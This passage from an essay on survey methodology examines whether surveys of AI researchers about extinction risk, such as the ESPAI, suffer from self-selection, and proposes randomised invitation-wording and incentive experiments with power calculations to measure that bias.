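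Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which is evidence against a very large ratio but very little evidence against a ratio of 1.4. Factors other than selection can also change these figures. The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, about as much as a ratio of 1.5 would change it. Asking about extinction in slightly different words produced shares between 41% and 51%.

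### The part that wording plays

R covers every reason worried researchers might answer at a different rate, such as recognising the organisers or having more free time. The wording of the invitation is only one of these reasons, and its effect may be small in the ESPAI because the emails did not mention risk.

Experiments on wording therefore do not provide a value for R. In the Canadian postcard experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, people recruited with the COVID-19 postcard had about 1.4 times the odds of agreeing that the illness can be serious. This is close to the 1.38 needed to move the ESPAI's median, but it compares two groups of respondents with each other, whereas R compares people who hold a view with people who do not.

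If wording changes only who answers, the odds ratio between two invitations equals one invitation's R divided by the other's, because the true odds in the population cancel out. An odds ratio of 1.4 could come from an R of 1.1 for the health postcard and 1.54 for the COVID-19 postcard. It could also come from 0.8 and 1.12, in which case the health postcard attracted too many unworried people. If the postcards also changed people's answers, the odds ratio includes that change too.

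An experiment on AI researchers would have the same limit. It could measure how much an explicit invitation adds to R, but not how large R was to begin with.

### The missing experiment

No published survey of AI researchers appears to have randomised the topic stated in its invitation, or to have reported opinions separately for people offered different payments. The ESPAI's organisers have come close several times, including with the informal logo trial in 2022 and the randomised payment pilot in 2023. Their account of the pilot covers response rates but not opinions.

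The pilot could not have shown much about opinions. Even at a 15% response rate, each group would have had only about 150 respondents, enough to detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more in the share giving at least 10%. The organisers also extended the payment to everyone, so payment no longer distinguished the two groups.

Researchers missed another opportunity to test wording in 2022. AI Impacts reports that it and another team randomly divided authors from two conferences between their surveys. If both teams had asked the same question about risk and described their surveys differently, they would have come close to running an experiment on wording with almost no extra work. Differences in sponsor and questionnaire would still have made the effect of wording harder to isolate.

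A proper version would randomly split a list like the one from 2023, with about 18,500 working addresses, into two halves. One half would be invited to a survey on "the future of AI progress", and the other to a survey on "the future of AI progress and the risk of human extinction". The topic should be in the subject line, since many recipients read nothing else. Everything else should match, including the sender, the reward and the dates of the reminders.

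Each person's private link would record which invitation they received, and all the links would lead to the same questionnaire and opening page. The organisers would have to send both versions at the same time, unlike the batches in the logo trial.

Two practical problems could hide a real effect. First, colleagues may compare emails, and the differences would reveal the experiment's purpose. The organisers could assign whole laboratories to one version, though this would reduce precision somewhat because people in the same laboratory tend to resemble each other. Second, recipients who know the ESPAI will expect questions on extinction whichever invitation they receive. Asking respondents at the end what they had expected the survey to cover would give a rough check on this.

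### What it could detect

The usual standard for planning such an experiment is an 80% chance of finding a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that meets this standard is approximately

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the proportion being compared and n is the number of people in each group. The square root is the standard error of the difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors needed for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the additional number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

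With a response rate of 15% and 9,250 people invited in each group, the standard error of the difference in response rates is 0.525 percentage points, and the detectable difference is about 1.5 points. Opinions can be compared only among respondents, of whom each group would have about 1,390. If 38% of them give at least a 10% chance, the standard error is 1.84 points and the detectable difference is about 5 points.

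A rise from 38% to 43% would mean that an explicit invitation multiplies R by about 1.24. The experiment would probably miss a smaller effect, but it would almost certainly detect one large enough to matter for the median. If 50% of respondents gave an answer of at least 5% under one wording and 58% did under the other, the chance of a significant result would be about 99%.

The smallest detectable difference in opinion depends heavily on the response rate. At the 6.2% response rate of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, it would rise to 8 points with the full list of 18,500 and to 11 points with that survey's own list of 9,407.

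| Groups compared | Addresses per group | Respondents per group | Detectable difference in response rate | Detectable difference in share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the list | 9,250 | 1,388 | 1.5 points | 5 points |
| Two thirds out of three | 6,167 | 925 | 1.8 points | 6 points |
| Two eighths out of eight | 2,313 | 347 | 2.9 points | 10 points |
| Two halves, with a 6.2% response rate | 9,250 | 574 | 1.0 point | 8 points |

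### Adding the sponsor and the length

The organisers could vary the sponsor and the length in the same mailing. With two versions of each of the three features, there are eight different emails, each sent to an eighth of the list. Half of the list still receives the explicit topic and half the vague one, with sponsors and lengths balanced between them, so the average effect of each feature can be estimated almost as precisely as in the simple experiment.

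The design has a drawback when the features affect each other. Suppose an AI safety organisation's name deters dismissive researchers only when the email also mentions extinction. To detect this, the organisers must compare the effect of wording under one sponsor with its effect under the other. The smallest detectable difference then doubles, from 5 points to about 10, and getting back to 5 would take four times as many addresses, which the field doesn't have, at least not at six venues. Adding a third version of any feature also makes effects harder to detect, as the second row of the table shows.

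Testing three features also creates three chances of a false alarm. If the organisers used a stricter threshold for each test to compensate, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 5 points to about 6. A better plan may be to name one main test in advance, the effect of wording on the 10% share, and treat the rest as exploratory.

Unlike Tourangeau and colleagues, the organisers of an AI survey should name real sponsors. For instance, half of the emails could name only a university, and the other half could also name an AI safety organisation that is involved. The announced length should be true as well, so the organisers should compare emails that say the survey takes about 16 minutes with emails that leave the length out. They would learn little about longer surveys this way. To test those, they would have to change the questionnaire itself, keeping the question on long-run outcomes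 in the same early position in each version.

### New people or new answers?

Suppose the experiment finds that 40% of the vague group and 49% of the explicit group give at least a 10% chance. The nine-point gap could come from self-selection, a measurement effect or both.

Facts recorded before the invitations went out can help to tell these apart, because the invitations can't change them. For example, a researcher may have published on AI safety or signed one of the public statements about AI risk that circulated in 2023. The organisers can look up these facts for everyone on the list, including those who never reply.

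In the invented example below, each version of the invitation goes to 9,000 people, 1,000 of whom have a public record of concern about AI risk.

| | Vague invitation | Explicit invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents with a record of concern | 150 | 300 |
| Respondents without one | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share of the first group giving at least 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Share of the second group giving at least 10% | 35% | 40% |
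| Share of all respondents giving at least 10% | 40% | 49% |

The explicit invitation doubled the response rate among people with a record of concern and did not change it among the rest. If respondents to the explicit invitation had given the same answers as respondents from the same group who got the vague one, 44% of them would have given an answer of at least 10%. The change in who answered therefore accounts for four of the nine percentage points, and higher answers within each group account for the other five.

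Those five points could reflect who responded rather than a measurement effect. Among the 8,000 people without a public record, the explicit email may have attracted those who were privately worried about AI and put off the rest. More detailed records would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Researchers who study voting can check survey answers against turnout records. *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents* describes an experiment in which the organisers knew who had voted and told some people that the survey was about politics. They could measure selection bias by comparing respondents' true turnout with that of everyone invited, and misreporting by comparing respondents' reported turnout with their true turnout. Describing the survey as political increased only the selection bias, and that result was marginally significant. Misreporting can't be measured this way in an AI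 survey because there is no record of researchers' true opinions about extinction.

Rare traits also give imprecise estimates. If 4% of the list had signed a statement, each group would contain 370 signatories. The experiment could reliably detect a rise in their response rate from 15% to about 23%, but not a much smaller rise. Instead, the organisers could combine many weaker clues, such as field, country and past publications, into a single prediction of each person's answer. They could then check whether the explicit invitation attracted people with higher predicted answers.

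The records should also cover people who have publicly written against the focus on extinction. If these critics answered the explicit invitation more often than the vague one, that would be direct evidence that naming the topic draws critics who want to object. If they answered it less often, that would support the explanation that critics avoid the subject.

A second random split, made after people enter the survey, would isolate the measurement effect better. Half of those who came through the vague invitation, and everyone who came through the explicit one, would first see a page stating that the survey covers extinction risk. Both halves of the vague group chose to enter after seeing the same invitation, so a difference in their answers would come from the page, provided that few people left on seeing it. Comparing the half that saw the page with the explicit group would show mainly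 selection. This design would be less precise, with a detectable difference of about 7 points for the effect of the page.

Earlier answers are another possible record. For its 2022 round, AI Impacts recontacted people who had answered surveys in 2016 and 2019 and asked them the same questions again. A wording experiment among past respondents could compare each person's new answer with the old one, as in the gun control experiment. But these people have all agreed to such a survey at least once, and many will remember the question about extinction, so a vague invitation would not hide the topic from them.

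### Getting at the ratio itself

Even a perfect wording experiment would leave R unknown, because both groups could share a large bias. Researchers could estimate R by varying the payment or the number of reminders, which should change how many people answer without changing what anyone believes. If the average opinion among respondents shifts as the response rate rises, the shift shows how willingness to answer is related to opinion.

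*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses this approach in a survey of academic researchers. Its organisers randomly assigned twelve combinations of four incentive options (none, a gift-card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both) and three reminder schemes. All the incentives and reminders raised participation. The analysis could then apply a standard correction for selection that the economist James Heckman published in 1979.

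The correction depends on assumptions about the people who would not answer under any of the offers. It can also miss a bias entirely. If a payment multiplied everyone's response rate by the same factor, R would be unchanged and the paid and unpaid groups would give the same answers, even if both groups were unrepresentative of the people invited.

Raising the response rate substantially in a small random sample would rely less on assumptions. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to estimate the bias. The forum user lilly had proposed a similar approach, offering $100 each to 4,000 randomly chosen people, which would cost about $120,000 if 30% of them answered. Grace replied that she had tried $100 in 2022 and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Lilly found this hard to believe, and Grace gave no figures.

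If money alone does not work, the organisers would need to use personal messages, phone calls or help from colleagues for perhaps a few hundred people. At a 15% response rate, the share of the field giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, based on the answers alone, because all or none of the other 85% might hold that view. At a 60% response rate, with the same split among respondents, the range would be 35% to 75%.
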